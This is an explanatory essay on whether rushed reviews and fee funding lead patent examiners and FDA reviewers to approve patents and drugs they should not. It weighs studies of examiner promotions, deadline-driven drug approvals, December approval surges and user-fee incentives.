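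However, Frakes and Wasserman found more rounds of letters, whereas efficient negotiation should lead to fewer. Among applications with fewer than three office actions, examiners sent 0.56 more office actions at GS-14 than at GS-7. Applications they handled at GS-14 were also 1.78 times as likely to lead to litigation, which would be surprising if the claims were well negotiated. Some of the additional grants may still be good. To find out how many, researchers would have to compare the wording of the claims that examiners allow before and after promotion.

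### Rushed rejections

Examiners also run short of time when they put off their work. In separate research on procrastination, Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners often write hurried, poor rejections as a deadline approaches, according to a review on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss new research. These rejections lead to more rounds of argument and longer waits for applicants.

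This can be reconciled with the finding that hurried examiners grant more patents, because a first rejection does not end the case. An examiner with a quota to meet can send a poorly supported rejection today and deal with the applicant's reply later, but eventually has to find a sound objection or allow the patent. Time pressure can therefore lead to bad rejections early in a review and bad approvals at the end.

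Wrongful rejections that last appear to be less of a problem. According to Jotwell, applicants are no more likely to appeal within the patent office when a time-pressed examiner rejects them. Appeals are an imperfect measure, though, because applicants can also respond to a weak rejection by arguing with the examiner or starting again.

Procrastination also complicates the case for more hours. If examiners leave work until the end of a period, they might use some of the extra time to start later. Shorter periods or staggered deadlines might then help as much as more hours, at lower cost.

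### Whether more hours are worth the money

Even if short reviews cause false approvals, preventing those approvals may cost more than it saves. Lemley (2001) defended light examination in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, estimating that at most 2 percent of patents ever lead to a lawsuit and fewer than 0.2 percent reach trial. He guessed that owners sue over, or earn royalties from, about 5 percent. Nearly two-thirds lapse early because their owners stop paying the fees. Lemley concluded that society should examine the few important patents closely in court and not spend money on the rest.

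Lemley tested this by imagining that the office doubled its average review from 18 hours to 36. Applicants would pay more in office fees and lawyers' bills, because stricter examiners would raise more objections. He put the extra cost at $1.52 billion a year. He assumed that the office would issue 10 percent fewer patents and that the $2.62 billion then spent each year on litigation and licensing would also fall by 10 percent, saving only $262 million.

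Lemley then tried assumptions much more favorable to his opponents. When courts ruled on a patent's validity, they were finding it invalid 46 percent of the time. If longer reviews eliminated 46 percent of all litigation and licensing costs, the saving would be $1.21 billion, still less than the cost of the longer reviews. He calculated that the same money could pay for over a thousand more hours of work on every patent that goes to court.

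Lemley had to guess how examiners would respond to more time. Frakes and Wasserman instead estimated this from 3.9 million applications, again using promotions, and reached the opposite conclusion.

| Effect of doubling examination time | Lemley | Frakes and Wasserman |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in patents issued | 10% | 27% |
| Fall in litigation | 10% | 44% |
| Applicants' legal bills | Rise | Fall by $301 million |
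| Yearly cost | $1.52 billion | $660 million |
| Yearly saving | $262 million | $904 million |

The 44 percent comes almost directly from the promotion results. An application is 1.78 times as likely to lead to litigation when an examiner reviews it at GS-14 as when the same examiner reviews it at GS-7, with about twice the time. Reversing that change would cut litigation to 1/1.78, or 56 percent, of its present level, a reduction of 44 percent. Because litigation falls by more than the number of patents, the patents that disappear must cause more than their share of lawsuits, or those that remain must cause fewer than before. Lemley had said that he did not know whether weak patents would attract more lawsuits or fewer, and he made a neutral assumption. The result is slightly at odds with the renewal data, in which owners seemed to care less about the additional patents.

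Litigation savings have a present value of $491 million a year, and fewer challenges before the office's own appeal board add $112 million. The total of $603 million is less than the $660 million in extra pay and overheads. Savings exceed costs only if they include $301 million from applicants' legal bills, which assumes that more time would reverse the 0.56 extra office actions at GS-14. Lemley expected stricter examiners to make more work for lawyers. Frakes and Wasserman found little evidence of higher fees per round, but no one has studied an office that actually doubled its examiners' hours.

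The cost estimate is also uncertain. Frakes and Wasserman multiply examiners' salaries by 2.04 to cover benefits, office space and other overheads. In their *Online Appendix to Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2019), they also try multipliers of 1.5 and 2.5, which would put the cost at roughly $490 million or $810 million. The full savings exceed even the higher figure. A Jotwell reviewer asks whether the office could hire so many more examiners of similar quality, and notes that it already spends nearly $3 billion a year on patents. The diminishing returns in the search model are another reason for caution.

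All these sums leave out the harm that an invalid patent does to customers and competitors. Frakes and Wasserman tried to include it for drugs. They imagined giving examiners 50 percent more time for the roughly 23,400 secondary drug applications that arrive each year. The extra time would cost about $20 million and save about $32 million in litigation, though the saving could plausibly be anywhere from $4 million to $47 million.

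The larger effect is on drug prices. If examiners had more time, their grant rate would fall by about 13 percentage points, and the last patent on an average drug would expire 162 days sooner. Courts would have removed about two-thirds of those extra days of protection anyway, which supports Lemley's faith in them, but that leaves 52 days. Across the 119 or so drugs that the FDA approves in a year, those 52 days add up to almost 17 years of earlier generic competition. Frakes and Wasserman value the benefit to buyers at $3.9 billion.

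Most of that $3.9 billion is money that drug companies would lose. The net gain from patients buying more of a drug once it is cheaper is only about $90 million. Lower profits might also discourage research. Depending on which earlier study of drug development is right, one year of longer reviews could prevent the development of 0.15 to 1.1 new drugs. On the higher estimate, the benefit to buyers would disappear if an average lost drug was worth more than $3.5 billion to society. Frakes and Wasserman leave this question open. A policy that prevents false approvals can therefore do harm if profits from those approvals were funding something useful.

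The office could increase examiners' hours without doubling them. GS-14 examiners complete nearly 60 percent of reviews and have the least time for each, so an extra hour should do the most good there. Frakes and Wasserman recommend more time, particularly for examiners at higher pay grades, in a proposal summarised by The Hamilton Project (2023). According to Jotwell, the office has been willing to try changes in examination but has not made its pilot programmes easy to evaluate. It could do so by choosing participants at random from the applicants who volunteer.

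## Drug approvals made close to a deadline

When the patent office promotes examiners, they get less time per application, while the applications stay much the same. Drug regulation has no similar natural experiment, so researchers have compared drugs by how close to a deadline they were approved. The FDA has worked to user-fee deadlines since 1992, and it approves some drugs in the last weeks before a deadline and others well before or after. If hurried reviewers overlook dangers, the drugs they approve in those last weeks should have more safety problems once patients take them.

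### A peak that moves with the deadline

In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn used records of new drugs since 1950 to compare drugs approved in the two months before the deadline with other drugs. They reported a surge of approvals in those two months, and more safety problems among the drugs approved then.

Carpenter and colleagues described the surge more fully in their 2012 paper, which covers 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the rate at which the FDA approved the drugs still waiting, adjusting for the size of the agency's staff and the company applying.

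Priority drugs have a six-month deadline. In the sixth month of review, the approval rate was 17.5 times as high under the deadline as it had been before deadlines existed. In the fourth month it was only about twice as high, and in the eighth about 1.5 times. (Carpenter and colleagues describe these figures as ratios to a common baseline, but their before and after figures are exact reciprocals, so each one must compare the same month in the two periods.)

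The FDA at first had twelve months to review standard drugs, and approvals peaked in the twelfth month. When the deadline for later applications fell to ten months, the approval rate in the tenth month rose sharply. The deadline itself must have affected the timing of the FDA's decisions, because drugs did not suddenly become easier to review in 1997. The newer peak is less distinct, however, because approvals in the tenth month were not significantly more frequent than in the eleventh or twelfth.

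All these drugs eventually won approval, so the data cannot show whether refusals also cluster before the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a refusal at that point hands the work back to the company and puts the FDA's reputation at much less risk.

### The FDA's rebuttal

The FDA immediately disputed the safety findings. It could not reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, and it published its own count. The FDA followed 314 new drugs submitted from 1993 to 2004 until the end of 2007, recording safety withdrawals and new boxed warnings, the most serious warnings on a drug's label.

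In July 2008 Carpenter published a correction. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety* reports that he admitted leaving out "four or five" boxed warnings but replied that the FDA had missed many too. He also released his data and a 151-page memo. The table compares the figures, and its third row gives the number of individual drugs on the FDA's list.

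| | Approved near deadline | Approved at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn (FDA) | 5 of 88 (5.7%) | 6 of 226 (2.7%) |
| New boxed warning (FDA) | 10 of 88 (11.4%) | 19 of 226 (8.4%) |
| Either problem (from the FDA's list) | 13 of 88 (15%) | 23 of 226 (10%) |
| Either problem (Carpenter, March 2008) | 14% | 3% |
| Either problem (Carpenter, corrected) | 15% | 5% |

In the FDA's data, deadline drugs still did worse on both measures, but the gaps could easily be due to chance. If deadlines made no difference, a gap at least as large would appear about 19 percent of the time for withdrawals (p = 0.19) and 40 percent of the time for boxed warnings (p = 0.395).

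Carpenter and the FDA found the same rate of problems among drugs approved close to a deadline. They disagreed about how many drugs in the comparison group, those approved at other times, had problems. Carpenter's rate of 5 percent implies about 11, and the FDA listed 23, so the dispute was over about a dozen drugs.

Reasonable people could disagree about how to count several of those drugs. Eight of the 23 are psychiatric medicines that received boxed warnings between January 2005 and September 2006, when the FDA was adding such warnings to whole classes of antidepressants and antipsychotics. A warning for a whole class is weak evidence of how carefully anyone reviewed a particular drug in it. Excluding those eight lowers the comparison rate to about 7 percent and makes the gap statistically significant. But the deadline group needs similar corrections. The diabetes drugs Avandia and Actos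 received their warnings on the same day, and the list counts two forms of the antibiotic Trovan as separate drugs. Removing the two diabetes warnings and counting Trovan once makes the gap insignificant again.

The definition of a deadline also matters. For standard drugs submitted after the 1997 law took effect, the FDA counted approvals in the ninth or tenth month as deadline approvals. But the ten-month goal was phased in, applying to only 30 percent of standard applications in fiscal year 1999 and reaching 90 percent in 2002, according to *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007). The FDA approved Elidel, a skin cream, in December 2001, two days short of twelve months after the company applied. It counts as approved away from the deadline, although reviewers may still have been working towards a twelve-month goal. The FDA cautions that its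 time frames do not necessarily match the goals for individual applications.

The FDA's figures included too few withdrawals to settle the question. They imply that the odds of withdrawal were 2.2 times as high for deadline drugs, with a margin of error from about a third lower to seven times higher. If two of the six withdrawn drugs in the comparison group had belonged in the deadline group, the difference would have been statistically significant. The FDA showed that the 2008 result was fragile, but its data are also consistent with a large effect.

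### Later studies of the same deadlines

In the 2012 paper, Carpenter and colleagues studied 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. They compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with all the others, adjusting for the disease each drug treats, its novelty, its priority status, the year of submission and the company's experience.

Compared with drugs approved at other times, deadline drugs had 3.3 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Deadline drugs approved after 1995 also had about 70 percent more safety alerts. Manufacturers discontinued some doses or forms of deadline drugs more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. The results were broadly similar when Carpenter and colleagues matched each deadline drug with similar drugs approved at other times.

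The estimates remain very imprecise, with standard errors that imply ranges of roughly 1.2 to 9 for boxed warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. The estimate for withdrawals is three times the simple ratio in the FDA's data, so much of it may depend on the statistical adjustments. Adjusting for disease is sensible because many of the comparison group's warnings were for psychiatric drugs, but dividing a handful of withdrawals among 137 diseases leaves few close comparisons.

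Schick, Lanthier and Clark Nardinelli reanalysed the 2012 results in *Time Enough for Safety*. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had responded to the 2008 study. The three reported clear errors in the data and said the analysis had left out obvious confounding variables. Once they had corrected the data and added such variables, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

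A separate team, Downing and colleagues, found the link again in a 2017 *JAMA* study of 222 drugs and biologics (medicines derived from living organisms) that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, these products had three safety withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 FDA safety communications, which together affected 32 percent of them, according to Healio (2017). The FDA approved about 24 percent of the products near a deadline. These had a significantly higher rate of safety events in an analysis that adjusted for other product features, as RAPS also reported. Psychiatric drugs had 3.8 times the rate of other products, which supports adjusting for disease.

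This is useful support because Downing and colleagues counted many more events than the FDA had in 2008. It is only partly independent, since the approval years overlap with those in the 2012 paper. It also includes only three withdrawals, so it is much stronger evidence about warnings than about drugs that should never have reached the market.

Even if the FDA approves the right drugs, a deadline could cause harm by making their labels worse. The label covers the doses, the dangers and the patients who should not take the drug, and reviewers settle it late in the process. In a sample of drugs approved between 1986 and 2006, Carpenter and colleagues found that the FDA was less likely to consult an outside advisory committee, which nearly always discusses the label, before approving drugs that faced deadlines. Among drugs with deadlines, those approved in the last two months also seemed less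 likely to go to a committee, but the difference was significant in only one of two models. If rushed labels are the main problem, some of the harm comes from good drugs with poor instructions, and refusing to approve those drugs would be the wrong remedy.

### Month-ends, Decembers and holidays

Reviewers also work towards dates other than user-fee deadlines. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers 3,312 American drug approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 approvals by regulators in Europe, Japan, China and South Korea up to 2014. December accounted for 15 percent of the American approvals and 21 percent of the others, compared with about 8 percent if approvals were spread evenly over the year.

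Approvals also rose towards the end of each month. American approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving, while approvals in the Asian countries rose in the week before Lunar New Year. Neither holiday had the same effect in the other region.

Official targets do not easily explain these surges. Review deadlines run from the date of each application and differ between countries. The FDA reports its output by fiscal year, which ends in September, so an annual quota should produce a rush in September rather than December. Cohen and colleagues conclude that reviewers want to finish pending reviews before a natural break.

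Cohen and colleagues then compared drugs that treat the same disease and won approval in the same year, using reports of adverse effects from the United States and the European Union. Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reports. Drugs approved in the last ten days of a month had roughly 24 percent more in the United States and 8 percent more in Europe. Some of these estimates are only marginally significant. Popular drugs generate more reports, but the American results held when the researchers adjusted for how widely patients used each drug.

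In some years, regulators approved few drugs before December and then many that month. Cohen and colleagues found that when December's share of the year's approvals was 9 percentage points higher, each December drug had about 10 percent more adverse reports. They could not see how many applications were waiting, so the cause could be either a heavier workload or embarrassment at a low annual total.

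By one estimate, drugs approved in December cause at least 1,400 additional deaths a year in the United States and the European Union. The estimate assumes 77 December approvals a year, about 1,200 adverse reports for a typical drug, and a 20 percent increase in reports for drugs approved in December. That gives about 18,500 extra reports, of which 7.6 percent involve deaths. The figure is very rough, because a report records a suspicion that a drug did harm, many cases go unreported, and a patient who died while taking a drug may have died of the disease. It also leaves out patients who benefited from getting the drug sooner.

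The surge in approvals seems odd for agencies whose default outcome is refusal. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the informal default is closer to approval, since the FDA approves about 60 percent of applications and the press and politicians judge it by how many drugs it approves. Companies and patients also complain immediately when it refuses a drug. However, Cohen and colleagues had no dates for refusals, so they could not rule out that regulators also rush out refusals in December.

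### Hurried decisions or difficult drugs

All these comparisons share a weakness, because reviewers do not choose at random which drugs to approve near a deadline. A drug with worrying trial results raises more questions, so its review may use all the time available. If it later causes harm, that may be because it was riskier from the start. Drugs approved near a deadline could therefore have more safety problems even if the deadline had no effect on the quality of reviews.

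If difficulty were the whole explanation, drugs approved soon after a deadline should have at least as many problems as those approved just before it. Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2007 that drugs approved just before the deadline had substantially different safety records from drugs approved later and from those approved very early. That counts against difficulty as the whole explanation. But a later approval often follows a refusal and a new submission, so the FDA has had more evidence and more time to improve the label.

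This also means that the FDA's comparison group mixes some of the hardest cases with drugs that were easy enough to approve early. Of the group's 23 troubled drugs, 19 had gone through two or more rounds of review. These differences in difficulty could make the deadline drugs look either better or worse by comparison. A fairer test would compare only drugs that the FDA approved in the first round.

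Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, found that drugs with priority review or a boxed warning at approval were more likely to have serious problems later. Other easily measured information from the review generally did not predict these problems. The researchers suggest that current review data may not reveal these dangers, in which case more review time would not help. Their findings do not establish this, because a careful reviewer may notice a pattern in the trial results that no simple variable captures.

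Cohen and colleagues tested more directly whether the drugs approved in the December surge were harder to review. These drugs were no more likely to have a new chemical structure or a new biological target, and they had not been under review for unusually long. The researchers also used the application dates of American drugs to work out when each decision was due, and found that drugs with decisions due in December had no more adverse reports than others. This suggests that companies were not timing risky applications to take advantage of a lax month.

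The same result is hard to explain by hurry. If reviewers are careless in December, drugs due that month should have worse outcomes. Perhaps few of those drugs received their decisions in December, which would make the test weak. Or perhaps the careless reviews are of drugs due in January or February that reviewers decide on early to reduce their backlog. Comparing drugs due in those two months with drugs due in, say, April would help to show which is right.

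Grouping drugs by due date has a great advantage over grouping them by approval date. Difficulties in a review can delay approval until close to the deadline, but they can't change the due date, which depends on when the company applied. Researchers could use the same approach to study a rule change by comparing all the drugs submitted shortly before and after 1 October 1997, when the shorter deadline began to apply, regardless of when the FDA approved them. The gradual introduction of the ten-month goal would make any effect harder to see, and the comparison would be reliable only if nothing else important changed at the same time.

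In the 2012 paper, Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs approved in the same months of review before deadlines existed. If difficult drugs simply take that long to review, both groups should have had similar safety records, but the results supported the paper's main finding. The comparison only partly addresses this alternative explanation, because a deadline also changes which drugs are approved in a given month of review. Some drugs that would once have taken fourteen months now finish in twelve.

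Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, avoided that problem by comparing all new drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. They found no significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings. This is evidence against a large overall increase in danger, but the comparison could easily miss a smaller one. Suppose deadlines raised the rate of serious problems from 5 to 15 percent for 28 percent of drugs and did not affect the rest. The overall rate would rise only from 5 to 7.8 percent, which a study with 300 drugs in each period would usually fail to detect. The law also paid for more reviewers, which could have offset any harm from the deadlines.

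Random assignment would be the most convincing design. An agency could randomly give similar applications goal dates of ten or twelve months, then compare all the applications in each group, including those refused. Detecting a change in withdrawals would require a great many drugs, but an independent second review of each file and label would give an answer sooner. Without such a trial, the evidence that deadlines change the timing of approvals is much stronger than the evidence that they make approvals less safe. Hurry probably does some harm, since the pattern appears in several data sets and persists in some of the tests that account for difficulty, but the size of the harm is very uncertain.

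### Newer drugs and thinner evidence

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2026) is more relevant to how drug approval has changed than to deadlines. It followed cancer drugs that the FDA approved between 2011 and 2020 on early signs of benefit, while requiring further studies to confirm that benefit. It covered the FDA's later safety actions up to April 2025, which ranged from added label warnings and precautions to market withdrawals. Earlier research had found such actions to be more common for drugs approved through the FDA's faster pathways than for those approved through the standard one. That difference does not isolate the effect of a deadline, because accelerated approval lets a company apply with less evidence, which is different from giving reviewers less time to read it.

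*Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) examined every novel drug that the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024 and found a steady decline in the number of studies supporting each approval. Estimates from the 1990s and 2000s may therefore not reflect the effect of a deadline today. Reviewers with fewer studies to read may feel less hurried, but those studies may also contain fewer signs of danger.

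## What fee funding and repeat filings do to decisions

The 1992 law that gave the FDA its deadlines also provided money to hire reviewers, and it collected that money from drug companies. Debates about user fees often treat these three changes as one, but they are separable. An agency could collect fees from applicants without accepting deadlines, or accept deadlines in return for tax money, and it could be well or poorly funded in either case. Bad decisions at a fee-funded agency might come from its dependence on applicants, from a shortage of money, or from the conditions attached to the money, and the remedy depends on the cause.

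### How patent grants pay for examination

In 1991, Congress made the US patent office rely almost entirely on fees. Filing charges cover less than half the cost of examination, and the office recovers the rest from the owners of granted patents. They pay an issue fee when the patent is granted and renewal fees after 3.5, 7.5 and 11.5 years, though issuing and renewing patents costs the office very little. In fiscal year 2016, according to Frakes and Wasserman, the office collected $880 million in examination fees, $274 million in issue fees and $1,214 million in renewal fees.

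The table shows what a single application was worth to the office at 2016 rates, excluding the issue fee and assuming that every examination costs the average amount.

| | Large company | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Examination fees | $1,600 | $800 |
| Cost of examination | $4,200 | $4,200 |
| Balance if the office refuses | –$2,600 | –$3,400 |
| All three renewal fees | $12,600 | $6,300 |
| Balance if the office grants and the owner always renews | +$10,000 | +$2,900 |

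In her testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Promoting the Useful Arts*, Wasserman (2019) said she knew of no other federal agency whose main decision affected its budget so much. She pointed out that the FDA receives no extra fee for approving a drug.

Examiners do not receive any of the fees, so fees could influence their decisions only if managers passed the financial pressure on to them or if they worried about the office's finances. Managers could encourage leniency in particular technical fields, since each field has its own units, and senior examiners may remember that overtime ended when fee income fell.

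### Which applications should gain if money matters

Frakes and Wasserman (2013), in *Does Agency Funding Affect Decisionmaking?*, looked at which kinds of applications saw the largest rise in grant rates after 1991, because a rise in the overall rate might only mean that inventors had sent in better applications. If fees influence decisions, grant rates should rise most for large companies, which pay full fees, and in fields where owners usually renew their patents. About 94 percent of semiconductor patents were renewed at the first deadline, compared with 62 percent of patents on amusement devices.

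They compared the changes in grant rates for different kinds of applicant. For large and small ones, the calculation is:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{large}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{small}}$$

Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general change in standards, cancels out. So does any permanent difference between the groups.

After 1991, the patent grant rate for large applicants rose by 6.4 percentage points relative to small ones; the average for all applications was about 70 percent. When two fields' renewal rates differed by 10 points, the grant rate in the field with more renewals rose by 5.9 points relative to the other. This estimate is less precise, with a range of about 2 to 10 points. Large companies did not become more selective about what they filed, which might have explained the rise in their grant rate. If anything,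 the number of applications they filed grew faster than the number from small firms.

Frakes and Wasserman also tested whether the patent office always pursues revenue or does so only when it is short of money. They scored its financial health each year by comparing the fees from existing patents with the cost of examining pending applications. A 25 percent improvement in the score cut the 5.9-point difference between fields by about half. They concluded that officials care about the office's mission and compromise their standards only when the office lacks the money to carry it out.

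The evidence for that conclusion is mixed, because another change happened at about the same time. Until 2003, Congress kept part of the office's fee income for other purposes, which made extra grants worth less to the office. In 2002, for instance, Congress let the office spend $1.05 billion of the roughly $1.35 billion it expected to collect. The advantage for large applicants rose from about 3 points while Congress was taking fees to about 12 points afterwards, which supports the idea that the office responds to money it can keep. But when Frakes and Wasserman accounted for both influences, financial health no longer had a clear effect on the difference between high-renewal and low-renewal fields, though it still had one on the gap between large and small applicants.

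The timing of renewal fees raises another doubt. An office that grants more patents during a budget crisis collects only the issue fees right away and waits three and a half years for the first renewal fees. Owners also seem to drop many of the extra patents that hurried examiners grant, so those patents would bring in less than the average for their field. The extra grants might still be worthwhile in a long shortage. The study has no independent check of the patents' validity, such as a European decision on the same invention, so it is stronger evidence of a change in who gets patents than of a rise in false approvals.

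In its *UAIA Fee Study Framework for Analysis*, the USPTO replies that the concern is out of date, because the America Invents Act of 2011 lets it cover a shortfall by changing its fees. However, new fees require rulemaking that can take years, and the 2013 fee schedule left the balance between examination fees and later fees almost unchanged. In fiscal year 2016 the office still collected about $200 million less than Congress had authorized it to spend. A reserve fund covered $148 million of the gap.

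### Refused applicants who come back

Granting a patent also saves the office work, because after a final rejection an applicant can pay for another round of examination or file a new application based on the old one. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Does the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Grant Too Many Bad Patents?* (2015), calculated that such repeat filings rose from 11 percent of all applications in 1980 to 40 percent in 2012. The office also loses money on them. Around 2010, it charged large companies $810 for another round of examination that cost the office about $1,700.

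If a fraction $r$ of refused applicants try again, and the office refuses them each time, each refusal leads to an average of $r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots = r/(1-r)$ further reviews. That is a quarter of a review in a field where 20 percent try again, and one and a half reviews where 60 percent do. An office that wants to shrink its backlog therefore avoids six times as many further reviews by granting a patent in the second field as in the first.

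A refusal closes a case only if the applicant gives up, so a grant closes it more reliably. A grant does not always end the case either, because some companies keep a related application open so they can later write claims that cover a competitor's product. But most repeat filings in the study were requests for another round of examination, which applicants use almost exclusively after the examiner has rejected everything.

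Frakes and Wasserman used records of 4.7 million applications to test whether the office acts on this incentive. They compared fields where refused applicants often try again, such as software, medical devices and genetics, with fields where they seldom do, such as furniture and clothing. From 1991 to 1994 the office's finances were healthy, and grant rates in the two groups moved together. Then its finances worsened, and the backlog, which had grown by 14 percent in the first half of the 1990s, grew by 114 percent in the second half and another 190 percent in the 2000s.

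Between 1994 and 1995, the grant rate in fields with many repeat filings rose by 11 percentage points relative to the others. By 2008 the difference was 16 points. The number of claims per patent also rose by about 1.3 in those fields relative to the others, so the office seems to have granted more in each patent as well as granting patents more often. Repeat filings fell in the same fields, as we would expect if applicants were getting what they wanted earlier.

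The speed of the change is a little suspicious. About two-thirds of the eventual gap appeared in a single year, and much larger increases in the backlog later added only 5 points. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that the office quickly reached the limit of the favoritism it would tolerate. Another possible explanation is a 1995 change in the law that made patents expire 20 years after the application instead of 17 years after the grant. Each further round of examination then used up part of the patent's life, which gave applicants a reason to refile less often and perhaps to accept narrower claims sooner. This would raise the grant rate even if standards stayed the same. In their earlier study of fees, Frakes and Wasserman accounted for the new term lengthening patents more in some fields than in others, and their results held.

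The pattern was stronger in fields with more senior examiners. This is evidence against the explanation that applications improved in general, since that should have affected junior examiners' fields as well. But a shortage of time could also explain the difference, because senior examiners get about half as many hours per application and may have struggled most. The shortage of time and the incentive to clear the backlog both push towards approval, so their effects are hard to separate.

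The 2013 and 2015 studies only partly confirm each other because they use the same records and the same measure of financial health. Some fields probably have both high renewal rates and many repeat filings, so the studies may attribute part of the same effect to different causes, one to revenue and the other to the backlog. Both incentives still favor granting when an office is short of money.

### What drug companies' fees bought

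Because drug companies owe the application fee whatever the FDA decides, the more useful question here is what the agency did with the money.

Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 applications that companies submitted between 1977 and 2000. Approval took 3.3 months less for every 100 people the FDA added to its drug review staff. The size of the budget appeared to matter much more than whether taxpayers or companies supplied it. The long period is useful because it includes fifteen years before the 1992 fees in which the staff grew or shrank.

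The exact figure depends on the statistical model. Carpenter's published notes on the study, *Commands and Estimates*, contain versions in which 100 more staff shorten approval by 2.4 to 6 months. In most of these versions, a 1 percent increase in staff shortens approval by 1.4 to 3.1 percent. The queue model predicts this more than proportional response for a busy agency, where a little extra capacity removes a lot of waiting. But Carpenter cautions that the study was not an experiment and cannot fully separate the effect of extra staff from the effects of other changes at the time.

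The distinction matters for safety because a drug can reach the market sooner without a less careful review. If a file used to wait six months before anyone read it, adding a second reviewer can eliminate that wait while both reviewers work as carefully as before. If a deadline is set without adding staff, the time has to come from somewhere else.

The 1992 law added staff and set deadlines. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2004) estimated their joint effect from 662 approvals. Approval times were already falling by 1.7 percent a year before the law. At that rate, they would have fallen from 24.2 months in 1991 to about 20.4 in 2002. They fell to 14.2 instead, so the law accounts for roughly six of the ten months saved. Most of the additional improvement came in the first five years.

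The FDA's review goals do not cover the time to final approval. The agency largely met its goal of answering 90 percent of standard applications within twelve months, but between 1992 and 1997 it approved only 14 percent of those it eventually approved that quickly. The rest took longer, often because the FDA's first answer was a list of problems for the company to fix.

### Whether faster approval did harm

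One way to look for harm is to count the drugs withdrawn from the market. At an FDA public meeting, a speaker reported eight safety withdrawals among drugs approved from 1981 to 1992 (2.8 percent) and eleven among those approved from 1993 to 2004 (3.1 percent). *Industry funding of the FDA* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2005) also found that the withdrawal rate had not changed. When congressional auditors reported a recent increase, the FDA said it was not "real", according to Pink Sheet's *Rx Approval Times Depend On Amount, Not Source, Of FDA Funds* (2003).

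These comparisons are only partly reassuring. With eight and eleven withdrawals, a doubling of the true rate could easily go unnoticed. The FDA had also had less time to discover problems with the newer drugs.

According to Pharma Manufacturing, researchers from Harvard Medical School, Public Citizen and other institutions found that 26.7 percent of drugs approved after the user-fee law received a boxed warning or left the market, compared with 21.2 percent of those approved before it. Begosh and colleagues had found no significant difference between the two periods in boxed warnings alone. Such comparisons also reflect changes in how readily the FDA issues warnings, and they cannot show whether deadlines, fees or new kinds of medicine caused any difference.

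Mary Olson credited user fees in 2002 with a 50 percent increase in the speed of review. In *The risk we bear* (2008), she compared reports of serious adverse reactions to individual drugs that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2001. Drugs with faster reviews had more such reports, after she adjusted for how many patients took each drug, their age, sex and health, how novel the drug was and whether it carried a boxed warning. After she accounted for review speed, user fees had little association with adverse reactions. This suggests that any harm the program did came from faster reviews, and that company money did not make reviewers more lenient in other ways.

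Olson also adjusted for whether a drug was already on sale abroad, which is important because patients in the first country to use a drug are the first to suffer its rare side effects. The FDA cites earlier access as a major success of the program, with half of new drugs reaching American patients first, compared with 8 percent before. Reports of harm could therefore rise in the United States even if reviewers were as careful as ever, because the agency could no longer learn from experience in Europe. Olson's adjustment should remove much of this effect, but it cannot account for dangers that reviewers noticed and she could not measure. Her study, like that of Cohen and colleagues, also counts only suspected reactions.

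Earlier treatment may still be worth more adverse reactions. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues tried to measure the benefits and harms in the same units in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005 working paper; journal version 2008). They estimated when each drug would have reached the market without the law, and used sales of 284 drugs to value the earlier access. They estimated that companies gained $11 billion to $13 billion and consumers $5 billion to $19 billion, for a combined gain of $18 billion to $31 billion. They converted this into the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life.

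The estimate of losses was deliberately a worst case. It counted every withdrawal of a drug approved under the law as a result of the law, and ignored the patients those drugs had helped. Even so, the loss was at most about 56,000 years of life.

The margin is smaller than it looks. Philipson and colleagues cite values of $100,000 to $300,000 for a year of life, but their range of 180,000 to 310,000 years corresponds to the lowest value. At $300,000, the same gain equals only 60,000 to 103,000 years. Much of the gain is company profit, which is a real benefit but did not keep any patient alive. Consumers' gains alone are 50,000 to 190,000 years at $100,000 per year of life, and 17,000 to 63,000 at $300,000.

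The worst case for safety is also incomplete, because it counts only withdrawn drugs and omits injuries from drugs that stayed on sale with inadequate warnings, where the evidence of harm from hurried reviews is strongest. However, the law probably did not cause most of the withdrawals, so 56,000 may be far too high. The calculation makes a reasonable case that faster approval did more good than harm in the 1990s. It does not show that deadlines were necessary, since the same staff might have achieved much of the gain without them.

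### Who sets the terms

Defenders of the fees argue that Congress had left the FDA too short of reviewers, and that companies were willing to pay for a service they needed. Carpenter and colleagues' findings on staffing support this. Fees now cover most of the cost of drug review. Berndt and colleagues put the share at 47 percent in 2002, and Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter critical of the program, put it at more than 60 percent in fiscal year 2014. The planned fee base for 2027, about $1.5 billion, is roughly ten times what the agency collected in 2002, without adjusting for inflation.

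Critics reply that companies have bought influence over how the agency uses its time, because they help set its goals at each renewal. The agency describes the early goals as "acceptable to FDA and new drug sponsors". Patients' groups can comment but do not pay the fees.

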